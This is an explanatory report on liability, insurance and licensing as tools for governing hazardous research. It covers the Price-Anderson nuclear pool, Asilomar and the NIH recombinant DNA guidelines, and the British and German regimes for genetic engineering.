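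Pielke argues that if nobody will insure a kind of research, governments should consider regulating it very strictly or banning it. Insurers' refusal is useful evidence that the work is too dangerous, but it is not proof. Farquhar and colleagues point out that only a few laboratories would buy this insurance, so modelling the risk could cost an insurer more than it expected to earn. They suggest that governments could subsidise the models.

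### How American nuclear operators share the cost

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to guarantee money for victims and remove a barrier to private investment. The amounts below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and applied in February 2025.

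1. The owner of a commercial reactor accepts all liability for nuclear damage to the public. After a severe release, it must also give up most of its legal defences.
2. The owner buys the most liability insurance available on the market, $500 million for each site.
3. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 large reactors share the excess equally, up to $158 million per reactor. This adds $15 billion.
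4. A 5 percent surcharge can raise each contribution to $165.9 million, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion. The industry's liability stops there.
5. Congress decides whether to pay for any remaining damage. The act does not specify where the money would come from.

Reactor owners have to pay into the pool only after an accident, and then no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years. Farquhar and colleagues criticise this because it leaves the whole industry with a large uninsured risk. They suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put up money in advance and lose it if a specified disaster happens.

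The state has a larger role outside the commercial nuclear industry. The Department of Energy covers the entire liability of its nuclear contractors, up to $16.6 billion per accident. To keep them careful, it can fine them for safety violations, and their staff can face criminal penalties. This arrangement is a closer parallel for government laboratories, where requiring private insurance might only move public money from one budget to another.

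No accident has yet used up the private insurance. The most expensive, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payments of about $71 million in current dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorsed the scheme in a 2021 report quoted in Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). But there has been no major accident to show how well the pool would work.

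Critics call the Price-Anderson Act's cap on nuclear liability a subsidy. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. For a similar accident in the United States, liability would be capped at about $48 billion, and victims or taxpayers would bear the rest. Congress has extended the scheme to 2065. Beyond Nuclear's *Biden approves extension of Price-Anderson Act* interprets the extension as a sign that Congress does not believe the industry's claim that new reactors are inherently safe.

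The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, replies that a right to sue is worth little if the defendant has run out of money. Without the act, an operator might go bankrupt long before paying $16.3 billion. Victims of a large accident could therefore receive more with the cap than without it.

Both arguments are sound, but they compare the act with different alternatives. Victims may well receive more under the act than they would under ordinary liability. But the act still subsidizes operators compared with a system in which they pay for all the harm they are expected to cause, the standard Farquhar and colleagues want to apply to research.

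The pool also gives each owner a reason to care how the others run their reactors, because every owner could have to pay for someone else's accident. An owner whose reactor fails contributes no more to the pool than any other owner does, although it also loses its plant.

A similar pool for dangerous pathogens would be much smaller. In 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses altered to spread through the air between mammals. If each contributed $158 million, they would raise $2.2 billion, but many universities would struggle to pay their share.

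### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Insurers pay for accidents, but legal scholars disagree about how often they also make their customers more careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) summarises the two sides. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compare insurers to regulators, because both set standards and monitor behaviour. Insurers have written safety codes, inspected customers, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical, and point to insurers that charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

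Trout argues that insurers have less to add where something else already makes firms careful, as when a manufacturer may lose sales if its product injures buyers. He expects insurers to do the most good where a catastrophe would hurt people who are not the firm's customers, and where the firm could not pay for the harm or expects a government rescue. Even there, the insurer has to reduce the risk by more than cover raises it by making firms less careful. It can do this by inspecting the firms it insures, charging safer firms less, leaving firms to pay part of any loss, or refusing cover.

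Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject but did not fund the research. He applies his framework to frontier AI developers and recommends requiring them to buy catastrophe cover from one specialised insurer, preferably owned by its customers.

By Trout's first test, dangerous pathogen research is a good candidate for insurance, because an escaped virus would mostly hurt strangers and few laboratories could pay for an epidemic. But an insurer might struggle to learn which precautions work. A car insurer sees thousands of crashes a year, while an insurer of 14 laboratories might wait decades for a serious claim. Meanwhile, a competitor that never inspected laboratories could offer lower premiums and appear just as successful.

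A single insurer owned by the laboratories would have no competitors to undercut it. It would still need to learn from inspections and near misses, and laboratories might conceal a near miss if reporting it raised their premiums.

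## Why did the United States control genetic manipulation through funding and not through liability?

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research, paid for most American experiments in genetic manipulation in the 1970s. In 1976, without waiting for Congress, it made safety rules for these experiments a condition of its grants. Members of Congress then tried to extend the rules to all such experiments, and two of their bills would also have made researchers strictly liable for injuries. Congress passed none of these bills. Anyone hurt by an experiment could still have sued under ordinary state law, but Congress did not adapt that law to the new research.

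### Scientists stop their own experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus, to bacterial genes and put the result into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*). SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York State, telephoned Berg to object. Berg asked other colleagues what they thought and postponed the part of the experiment that used *E. coli*. Donald Fredrickson, who describes the call in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1975 and had to deal with most of what followed.

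The technique soon became much easier. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California described an enzyme that let researchers splice together DNA from different organisms. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 his small committee asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment:

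- giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that their strain did not already have
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria or to DNA from other viruses.

The committee also asked NIH to write guidelines and called for an international conference. Its moratorium had no legal force, and many scientists protested. Even so, everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

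### The lawyers at Asilomar

The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. About 150 scientists attended, along with 16 journalists and four lawyers. The scientists spent most of three days on technical talks, and three of the lawyers spoke on the last evening.

*DNA and the Congressional Prerogatives* (English, 1978) recounts a warning that research on genetic manipulation might count as an "ultrahazardous activity", a legal category that brings strict liability. If an organism escaped, a laboratory could owe millions of dollars no matter how careful it had been. A court could also stop the work with an injunction.

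English quotes the writer June Goodfield on how a court would decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. The court would consider how severe the risk is, how grave the harm would be, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and how much the community values it. An activity can qualify without meeting all six criteria. Goodfield thought genetic manipulation plainly met the first four. A university could have replied that a laboratory is the right place for experiments and that these ones promised new medicines. The law was not settled, so the lawyers were predicting what a court might do.

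One of the speakers, the law professor Roger Dworkin, told the scientists that they might be liable if their work injured anyone. Dworkin (1978) recalled in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* that lawyers would have found this obvious, but it struck the scientists as "novel, shocking, and frightening". He also discussed workplace safety law and, according to Fredrickson, suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over their experiments. He advised them to regulate themselves too strictly rather than too loosely if they wanted to avoid outside control.

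The organisers spent most of that night drafting a statement. Several of them told Dworkin the next day that the legal discussion had greatly influenced it. Fredrickson thinks the lawyers strengthened the scientists' determination to reach an agreement. The morning after the drafting, a large majority voted to end the moratorium and resume most of the work with safeguards, while four or five people voted against.

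It is hard to say how much of this effect came from the fear of being sued, because the scientists heard about lawsuits and government control on the same evening, and Dworkin thought both frightened them. Working groups had proposed graded safeguards before he spoke, so the legal session probably did more to make the scientists agree on strict rules than to suggest what the rules should be. If so, liability influenced research before any accident had happened, by making scientists more willing to accept controls.

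### The NIH guidelines of 1976

A new NIH advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Fredrickson held a public hearing on the committee's detailed proposals in February 1976 and issued the final guidelines on 23 June.

The guidelines prohibited experiments with DNA from certain disease-causing organisms and toxins, as well as the deliberate release of any organism containing recombinant DNA. For other work, they specified a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment.

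The table describes the physical containment levels, based on Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. The last column comes from Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who helped draft the guidelines. He guessed that each researcher in a P1 laboratory would let 100,000 organisms escape a day, on clothing, through the ventilation or down the drain. If 1,000 researchers worked 300 days a year, 30 billion would escape each year. Each higher level would reduce that number about a thousandfold.

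| Level | Main precautions | Organisms escaping per year from 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Those of an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory | 30 billion |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for some operations | 30 million |
| P3 | Air flows inward through the whole laboratory | 30,000 |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets, which researchers reach into through fitted gloves | About 30, if the same ratio holds |

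Physical containment would therefore reduce escapes without ending them, so the guidelines also required researchers to use bacteria that would survive poorly outside the laboratory. Most worked with K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s. Ordinary K-12, with approved carriers for the foreign DNA, gave the lowest level of biological containment, EK1. For EK2 and EK3, researchers weakened the strain further. They could make it depend on nutrients scarce in nature, or alter it so that sunlight and bile acids would kill it. They then had to send NIH data on how well it survived.

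The two kinds of barrier worked together. English cites two biologists, Robert Helling and Sally Allen, on what an escaped bacterium would have to do to hurt someone:

1. survive and compete with other cells
2. enter someone's mouth
3. survive the journey to the bowel
4. multiply there, or pass its new gene to a bacterium that could
5. make the gene's product
6. release enough of it in an active form
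7. damage the gut or get the product into the rest of the body.

Suppose, for illustration, that each step had a one in ten chance of success. One escaped bacterium in ten million would then cause harm. On Curtiss's figures, 1,000 researchers would cause 3,000 harmful events a year in P1 laboratories, but only one about every 330 years in P3 laboratories. A weaker strain would lower the chance of surviving the first and third steps. Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps are independent, but a new gene that helped the bacterium survive might make several steps more likely at once.

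### What NIH could enforce

NIH (1976) announced that the guidelines applied to its own laboratories and to those of its grantees and contractors. Other federal research agencies soon adopted them for the work they funded. Private companies that took no federal money could ignore them.

A researcher who broke the rules risked losing NIH money. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped warn of the risks in 1973, called this "a powerful sanction" in evidence printed in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977). She said researchers had willingly destroyed material that the Asilomar rules allowed but the new guidelines prohibited.

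English gives a less flattering picture. A journalist who spent 95 days in a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, thought about half the researchers followed the guidelines carefully, while others seemed to care little. One visiting student had never looked up what level of containment his experiments needed. In 1977 the department that housed the laboratory used a biological component before NIH had certified it, though no harm resulted. One department cannot represent the whole country, but these were observations of daily work, whereas Singer was speaking for the system she had helped to create.

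Fredrickson chose guidelines over regulations for several reasons. NIH already had the power to issue guidelines to the people it funded, and scientists disliked them less. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, guidelines were also supposed to be easier to change as knowledge improved. Speed mattered too because, by Fredrickson's own account in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, scientists were starting to drift away from the Asilomar agreement and opponents in several towns were threatening to obtain local bans.

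The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH had a conflict of interest, because it would regulate research that it also paid for. A separate regulator would have avoided this conflict, but creating one would have required a new law.

Fredrickson (1977) told the Senate in *Summary Statement* that a federal committee had reviewed four existing laws and found that even together they would not clearly cover all genetic manipulation research. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1977) explains some of the gaps. The workplace safety law exempted state employers and applied only to "recognized hazards". The law on toxic substances exempted chemicals made for scientific experiments. The government also had power to stop communicable diseases from spreading, but to use it for all this research, it would first have had to show that the products might make people ill.

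### Cambridge makes the guidelines law

In 1976, without waiting for Congress, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and appointed a board of residents to study the problem. According to Talbot, the members included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. None knew anything about recombinant DNA when appointed. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony, and in January 1977 they recommended allowing the work.

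The council passed an ordinance on 7 February 1977 that made the NIH guidelines compulsory for all recombinant DNA research in the city, whoever paid for it. The ordinance also required each institution to write a safety manual, train its staff and check whether the bacteria were surviving in laboratory workers. Each institution's safety committee had to include someone from the laboratory staff and at least one community representative from outside the institution. A city committee would review every proposal and inspect the laboratories.

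The residents needed months of teaching, but they reached a decision that satisfied many scientists. Singer said their report should "quiet doubts" about whether lay people could deal with technical questions. Princeton, Berkeley and several other towns also made the guidelines compulsory, as did New York State and Maryland. Fredrickson feared that with so many local rules, researchers would face different requirements wherever they worked. English thought scientists might move to the places with the weakest rules.

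### The bills of 1977

Congress had several ways to fill the gap. Senator Dale Bumpers and Representative Richard Ottinger introduced S. 621 and H.R. 3191 in February 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy introduced S. 1217 for the Carter administration on 1 April. The main House bill, H.R. 7897, followed.

The Bumpers-Ottinger bills and S. 1217 both provided for federal licences, inspections and penalties. The Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), which included NIH, would have set the rules. Bumpers and Ottinger therefore wanted strict liability in addition to these federal controls.

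The Bumpers-Ottinger bills would have imposed liability "without regard to fault, for all injury to persons or property" that the research caused. S. 1217 had no such clause because the federal committee behind it thought state law should govern these claims. Some states might have treated the research as ultrahazardous, while others might have required proof of negligence.

S. 1217 was meant to prevent accidents, but the Environmental Law Reporter found that a licensed laboratory might use it to limit its liability. The bill defined DNA as hazardous if it posed a significant risk, or if it was in an unlicensed laboratory and nobody knew it to be safe. A licensed laboratory could argue that its work was therefore non-hazardous, and that a court should hold it liable only for negligence. The Environmental Law Reporter thought the factual basis for this argument weak, but if a court had accepted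 it, compensation would have been harder to win.

The Bumpers and Ottinger bills would have denied patents to anyone who did not follow the NIH guidelines and fully disclose the work. This would have put pressure on companies that had no NIH grant to lose. S. 1217 had no patent provision.

The Senate committee later rewrote S. 1217. The table compares the rewritten version with H.R. 7897 and a simpler bill that House staff drafted in early 1978. It draws on English and on *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a paper by Zimmerman, a House subcommittee adviser.

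| Clause | S. 1217, as amended | H.R. 7897 | Two-year bill of 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new federal commission with 11 members | HEW, supervising local biohazard committees | HEW |
| First safety rules | NIH guidelines, as a minimum | NIH guidelines, for 18 months | The parts of the NIH guidelines on containment and experiments |
| Fine | Up to $10,000 per violation | Up to $5,000 per violation | $5,000 |
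| Separate state or local rules | Allowed with the commission's consent if at least as strict | Allowed with HEW's consent if stricter and necessary for health or the environment | Same test as H.R. 7897 |

The 1978 bill would also have let HEW suspend its grants or ask a court to stop an experiment. Zimmerman considered fines essential for controlling private companies, which might have no HEW grant to lose.

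### Could anyone have insured the research?

Some people feared that private insurers could not afford to cover genetic manipulation, just as many doubted that insurers would have covered nuclear power without the Price-Anderson Act. A book published in 1977 called the research the "Achilles heel" of the insurance companies. The Environmental Law Reporter described the fear as well founded because the Bumpers-Ottinger bills imposed such strict liability.

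It gave no estimate of what a claim might cost. Any estimate would have been a guess, because insurers had no accidents to learn from and experts disagreed about whether a harmful organism was possible. Victims would still have had to prove which laboratory's organism made them ill, and a court would have had to decide who counted as a victim and how to divide the money.

Without insurance, a university probably could not have paid the damages from the accident people feared most. Fear of huge claims might still have led its administrators to cancel experiments, including safe ones. But concern about insurance doesn't explain why Congress passed no federal law, since S. 1217 and H.R. 7897 would have set safety rules without depending on an insurance market.

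### Why Congress passed nothing

Members of Congress introduced 12 bills in 1977 by English's count and 16 by Talbot's. More than 100 witnesses testified before Senate and House subcommittees, but no bill reached the floor of either chamber. Zimmerman says all the proposals used the NIH guidelines as their safety standards. Members argued over administrative details, and amendments slowed the bills in committee. Universities wanted federal law to override local rules, while environmental groups wanted towns to be free to set stricter ones.

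Scientists also lobbied Congress. In February 1977 NIH invited leading scientists to read passages from the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties. Fredrickson recalls that scientists and their organisations soon made strong appeals. Zimmerman thought many of them misunderstood administrative law and feared repression that nobody had proposed.

New evidence strengthened their case. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence on *E. coli* K-12. They agreed that the strain was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not turn it into a cause of disease. Their conclusion addressed the fear behind many of the rules, though it did not cover every other organism or virus that researchers might use.

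Some people who had raised the alarm changed their minds. Curtiss had supported the moratorium in 1974 and argued for even tighter restrictions. In 1977 he wrote to NIH that, except in very special circumstances, putting foreign DNA into certain weakened bacteria offered "no danger whatsoever to any human being". He described changing his mind as painful because it went against his earlier feelings. His letter circulated widely and carried more weight than assurances from someone who had always thought the work safe.

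Senator Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill. He cited work by the Stanford geneticist Stanley Cohen, which challenged the belief that researchers were creating organisms that could not arise in nature. Kennedy proposed extending the NIH guidelines to everyone for a year while a commission studied whether a permanent law was needed.

Even then, Congress could have passed the simpler two-year bill, which Fredrickson called the "most promising solution yet proposed", but it failed too. About a year later, he hoped nobody would revive the legislation soon. According to Katja Grace's case study of Asilomar for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Berg later gave another reason for the loss of interest in a ban. He thought people had begun to see the commercial possibilities.

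Opponents of the research had also gone to court. In May 1977 Friends of the Earth asked a federal court to stop all recombinant DNA experiments. The plaintiff in another case, *Mack v. Califano*, tried to block a government experiment meant to measure the risks. The court refused an injunction in March 1978, finding that NIH had taken "a hard look" at the consequences. So neither Congress nor the court in *Mack* replaced NIH's judgment with its own.

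### How NIH relaxed the rules

Flexibility had been one reason for choosing guidelines, and Fredrickson thought they needed revision within six months of their appearance. But NIH had not included a procedure for changing them, so they stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years. NIH published a proposed revision in September 1977 and another in July 1978, with public hearings after each.

| Date | Change |
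|---|---|
| 2 January 1979 | The revised guidelines took effect. They lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least hazardous. They also set up a procedure for further changes. |
| January 1980 | NIH let private companies register experiments and ask for approval voluntarily. |
| April 1980 | NIH issued containment recommendations for large-scale work, as companies prepared to make human insulin and other proteins in bacteria. |
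| By August 1982 | After revisions about every three months, the guidelines exempted many more experiments, lowered containment again and required less approval in advance. |

The 1979 rules gave outsiders a larger role while making experiments easier to carry out. Each local safety committee had to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the community. The national advisory committee grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Anyone could now propose a change to the rules, and NIH had to publish the proposal for comment before the national committee voted.

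Companies mostly cooperated, and by 1983, 51 had registered their safety committees with NIH. The National Library of Medicine says federal agencies used their existing powers to make private laboratories comply, but Talbot describes the scheme as voluntary. Grace thinks companies had strong incentives to follow the rules and more money than universities to spend on safety.

### Did self-regulation work?

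Supporters can point out that scientists stopped promising experiments without any legal order, and then accepted rules that made their work slower and more expensive. Grace credits Asilomar with improving laboratory safety in general, because many newcomers to the field had never learned to handle microbes properly. Berg believed that the scientists' openness also won them public trust.

These controls were only partly "self-regulation". Scientists began the moratorium themselves, but NIH could later withdraw grants, Cambridge could enforce its ordinance, and the threat of legislation gave researchers another reason to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that the original guidelines bound only research supported by NIH, yet NIH supported so much of the field that few academic researchers could avoid them. The same approach would be much weaker where private companies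 did most of the work with their own money.

The good safety record is weak evidence that the precautions worked, because harmless organisms would have made nobody ill even in a careless laboratory. Grace concludes that the feared dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, and adds that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers had believed.

Grace also considers what would have happened if the danger had been real. Suppose a dangerous organism escaped once a month, and better procedures halved the chance of escape. The procedures would prevent half the illness if the organism caused a brief stomach ache, but would delay the disaster by only about a month if it could destroy civilisation. Curtiss estimated that even 1,000 researchers in P3 laboratories would have released 30,000 organisms a year, so physical barriers alone could not have contained a microbe that could start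 an epidemic after a single escape.

Fredrickson argues that it is unfair to judge Asilomar by later findings that the hazards were absent or that the research was beneficial. Given what people knew in 1975, a pause was reasonable. But the scientists could have learned more before writing detailed rules. Fredrickson admits that they should have consulted more experts on infection, who understood how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. At Asilomar, a British bacteriologist asked the members of one working group whether they had handled germs that could cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little experience.

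The first rules were stricter than necessary because of a lack of expertise, but if the organism had been more dangerous, the same lack could have made them too weak. Grace found signs that scientists underestimated the risks of their own experiments while worrying about the risks of other people's. Dworkin complained that nobody at Asilomar considered whether the research should happen at all. The strongest opponents had stayed away and the participants wanted to get back to work, so it is doubtful that the same group would have agreed to a long halt if the evidence had been worrying but inconclusive.

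The scientists at Asilomar were a fairly small group who mostly depended on one funder and feared outside control. They agreed to burdensome precautions and later relaxed them as evidence accumulated. An essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society describes Asilomar as a "near-mythic" model of scientists governing themselves, but their system never had to contain a dangerous organism, and it did not provide for anyone such an organism might have hurt. NIH could have taken away a careless laboratory's grant, but the victims would have had to sue under state law and prove where the infection came from.

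## How did other governments combine licences with liability?

The NIH guidelines bound only people who took federal money, so private companies in the United States could ignore them. In 1978, Britain began requiring laboratories to report their genetic manipulation experiments, whoever funded them. Germany, Switzerland and New Zealand later passed laws that also covered private work, and added rules on who pays for harm. Germany and Switzerland made laboratories strictly liable even if they had obeyed every safety rule. New Zealand imposed strict liability only on those who broke the rules. In Britain, victims had to rely on the ordinary law.

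### Britain uses its workplace safety law

Paul Berg's committee requested a moratorium in July 1974. Within a month, the British research councils had set up a review of the benefits and hazards under Lord Ashby, and the Medical Research Council had told its staff to observe the moratorium, according to Taylor's *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms*. Taylor was secretary of the committee that later advised HSE on genetic work.

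The government published Ashby's report in January 1975. The education secretary, Fred Mulley, summarised it in Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament. Ashby's group wanted the research to continue under rigorous safeguards, with a code of practice and a central advisory service. It thought legal controls would be unreasonably difficult to introduce.

Ministers were less sure. Another working party had just recommended controls on laboratories that handled dangerous pathogens, and the government wanted to know whether similar controls would suit the riskier genetic experiments. In August 1975 it asked a new group led by Robert Williams, the director of the Public Health Laboratory Service, to consider this. Mulley asked scientists to wait for the group's report before starting work that they already knew might be seriously hazardous.

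Williams's group proposed introducing controls in two stages, Mulley told Parliament (Hansard, 1976). Laboratories would first agree voluntarily to begin experiments only with the knowledge and consent of a central advisory group. The government would then make regulations requiring them to notify that group. This gave Britain some control at once and let ministers see how the scheme worked before they wrote a fuller law. The government accepted the plan and set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) in 1976.

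The voluntary stage worked less well with companies. By 1978 GMAG had held talks with six of them, including Glaxo and ICI, about industry's reluctance to submit its experiments, according to a later answer in Hansard. GMAG offered to consider commercially sensitive proposals in confidence. The sub-committee that worked out the procedure had a chairman and 13 members, ten of whom worked for drug or chemical firms. Leo Abse, a Labour MP, asked whether so much secrecy served the public. He also said GMAG had expressed concern about a small minority of molecular biologists who disregarded the safeguards.

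From 1 August 1978, regulations required laboratories to notify both GMAG and HSE of genetic manipulation experiments. Abse wanted a licensing system too, but the education secretary, by then Shirley Williams, thought the government should first see how notification worked.

Notification had more force than it might seem, because Parliament had recently passed the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Taylor describes three parts to the system:

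1. The 1974 act required every employer to protect workers and the public as far as was reasonably practicable, weighing cost, time and trouble against the risk.
2. The 1978 regulations told HSE who was doing genetic manipulation and where.
3. HSE's inspectors visited, and used GMAG's guidance as the standard for judging whether the laboratory had met its general duty.

Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) could only advise, but a laboratory that ignored its advice risked prosecution under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The Act's general duty to protect people so far as is reasonably practicable resembles the negligence rule, except that an inspector can enforce it before anyone is hurt.

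Taylor says HSE started from the view that there was nothing special about genetic manipulation. That let Britain act without a new statute, whereas Congress was still arguing over bills in 1978. But the British regulations covered making a modified organism, not using it later in a factory or a field. For those later uses, HSE relied on voluntary notification until new regulations in 1989. The new regulations required 90 days' notice before anyone released a modified organism, and turned long-standing guidance on risk assessment and local safety committees into legal duties.

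HSE loosened other rules as experience accumulated. Under the 1989 regulations, a laboratory that had registered and assessed its risks could report low-risk work once a year, after doing it. Taylor credits the system with keeping standards high without hindering the technology. He was an official who helped run it, so he had reason to judge it favourably, but his account of the relaxation fits what NIH was doing over the same years.

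### Four classes of work in Britain today

The current rules date from 2014 and classify work with genetically modified micro-organisms by risk, whatever its purpose. A university and a drug company doing the same experiment therefore face the same requirements. The table is based on HSE's summary.

| Class | Risk | What the laboratory must do about the individual project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Assess the risk and take advice on the assessment, but not notify HSE |
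| 2 | Low | Notify HSE as well |
| 3 | Medium | Notify HSE and obtain consent |
| 4 | High | Notify HSE and obtain consent |

Even a laboratory that does only class 1 work has to notify HSE of its premises before first using them, and inspectors can examine its projects. Laboratories pay a fee for each notification, so the people who create the risk pay part of the system's running costs. Unlike the charge Farquhar and colleagues propose, the fee does not depend on the damage an escape could do.

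Any grading system is weakest at the first step, when the laboratory classifies its own work. A researcher who wrongly puts an experiment in class 1 will not tell HSE about it, so HSE may not discover the mistake until an inspection. The main safeguard is the laboratory's duty to take competent advice on the assessment.

Neither the 1978 regulations nor the 2014 rules created a special right to compensation. Someone harmed by a British laboratory's modified organism has to rely on the same law as someone harmed by the laboratory's solvents, and usually has to prove negligence.

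### Germany's permits

Germany's Genetic Engineering Act took effect in 1990. The 1993 version, translated as the *Act on the Regulation of Genetic Engineering* (1993), also sorted work into four risk levels. Level 1 covered work that posed no risk according to current scientific knowledge, and levels 2 and 3 covered minor and moderate risks. Level 4 covered work that posed a high risk or gave reasonable grounds to suspect one, so officials could apply the strictest controls without proof of danger.

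The 1993 act required a permit to build and run a laboratory for levels 2 to 4, and a notification for level 1. The rules for further work were stricter for companies than for researchers. A laboratory with a permit could begin further research at levels 2 to 4 after notifying the authorities, as long as the work stayed within its approved level. Further commercial work at those levels needed a new permit each time.

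In 2002, Germany simplified and sped up the procedures for work at the lower risk levels and strengthened official control before work begins at the higher ones, according to a committee document of the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament. DECHEMA's *Stellungnahme zur Regulation der Gentechnik* (2026), a statement from a society for chemical engineering and biotechnology, calls for further relaxation, with less record-keeping at level 1 after four decades of safe practice.

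Under Germany's Genetic Engineering Act (*GenTG*), as it stood in 2016, operating a laboratory without a required permit could bring up to three years in prison. The maximum rose to five years if the offence endangered someone's life, valuable property or an ecologically important part of nature.

### Strict liability on top of the permit

Section 32 makes the operator of a laboratory pay if traits that result from genetic engineering cause an organism to kill or injure someone or damage property. The victim does not have to show that anyone was careless. A permit is no defence, and the section has no exception for force majeure. If a third party helped to cause the damage, the operator still owes the victim the full amount but may recover some of it from that third party.

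The operator may also have to pay for damage to nature. If a modified organism damages a privately owned wetland, for example, the owner can restore it and claim the cost, even if restoration costs far more than the land is worth. The operator has to advance the money if the owner asks. But only someone whose property has been damaged has this right, so the section does little for wildlife that nobody owns.

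Section 34 helps the victim prove one part of causation. Suppose a laboratory modifies a bacterium that can already cause mild infections, and a neighbour falls seriously ill. The neighbour has to show that the modified bacterium made him ill. The court then presumes that the modification, rather than the bacterium's natural properties, was responsible. The laboratory can defeat the presumption by showing that the natural properties probably caused the illness.

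The presumption does not help a victim who cannot tell where the organism came from. Section 35 helps a little by letting victims demand information about a laboratory's genetic work, from the laboratory and the authorities that supervise it, if the facts suggest that the work caused their injury. Either can refuse if the law or someone's overriding interest requires secrecy. Neither rule helps a person who falls ill in an epidemic and does not know which laboratory to ask.

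The act also makes laboratories liable for harm from dangers that nobody could have recognised at the time, which German product liability law normally excludes. A legal opinion for VLOG (2025), the German association for food made without genetic engineering, traces this rule to the government's explanation of its original bill. The government regarded unknown risk as the main risk of the technology, so excluding it would have defeated the purpose of the liability rule.

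Under section 37, official approval to sell a modified organism, unlike permission to run a laboratory, removes the organism from the strict liability rules once it is on the market. Victims then have to rely mainly on product liability, but the company that holds the approval remains liable for defects that nobody could have detected.

In 2009 an appeal court in Frankfurt had to decide which rules applied to alleged damage from Bt 176, a modified maize. The authorities had approved the maize for sale but had suspended part of that approval by the time of the alleged damage. According to VLOG's opinion, the court therefore held that the strict liability rules could apply. Germany thus treats official approval as a substitute for strict liability when a product is on the market, but requires both for laboratory work, probably because an organism still under study has not been through the review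 that precedes a sale.

### The cap and the missing insurance duty

Section 33 limits what an operator owes under section 32. The limit was 160 million Deutschmarks (about €82 million) in 1993 and is €85 million in the 2016 text. If the claims from one accident total €850 million, each victim receives a tenth of their claim.

Under strict liability alone, the cap makes a rich company behave like one with only €85 million. The laboratory in the earlier example, with the amounts now in euros, could spend €50 million on equipment that cuts the chance of a €10 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. This would reduce its expected payments by only €850,000, so the laboratory would not buy the equipment, however large its assets.

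But section 37 leaves other claims intact, and victims who can prove carelessness can sue under the general Civil Code without this cap. For damage above €85 million, a German victim is therefore in much the same position as a British one. If a court would count the equipment as part of reasonable care, a company without it would risk everything it owned. The equipment would then be worth buying for a company with assets of more than about €2.5 billion, almost the same figure as for negligence alone in the earlier model.

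Section 36 was meant to ensure that the operator could pay up to the cap, or at least part of it. It requires the government to issue an ordinance making cover compulsory for laboratories at levels 2 to 4 and for anyone who releases modified organisms. The operator could buy insurance or obtain a guarantee from the federal government or one of the states. Section 39 provides for up to a year in prison for breaking the ordinance.

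More than 30 years later, the government had still not issued it. In February 2025 the Justice Ministry wrote to the German Insurance Association (GDV) to ask about the market, and GDV replied that April in *Gentechnikgesetz (GenTG)* (2025). As of 30 June 2026, an entry in the parliament's register of lobbyists, Lobbyregister's *Deckungsvorsorgepflicht für gentechnische Anlagen* (2025), still described the ministry as examining whether Germany needed the duty.

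GDV opposed it. It estimated that Germany had approved about 2,000 installations at levels 2 to 4 by 2024, and that most of these would probably be exempt because section 36 does not apply to the federal government, the states or other public bodies, such as most universities. For the rest, mainly drug companies and other research institutions, GDV said that insurance was available and that it knew of no problems with unpaid damage.

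The same letter gives reasons for doubt. Only a few insurers offer the cover, and many ordinary business policies now exclude genetic engineering, so a company has to negotiate an exception or buy a separate policy. GDV warned that a legal duty would make cover more expensive and perhaps scarcer, and that some laboratories might have to close because nobody would insure them. If so, some laboratories must now have less cover than the ordinance would probably require. But GDV has an interest in the outcome, because a duty would leave its members less free to design their own policies.

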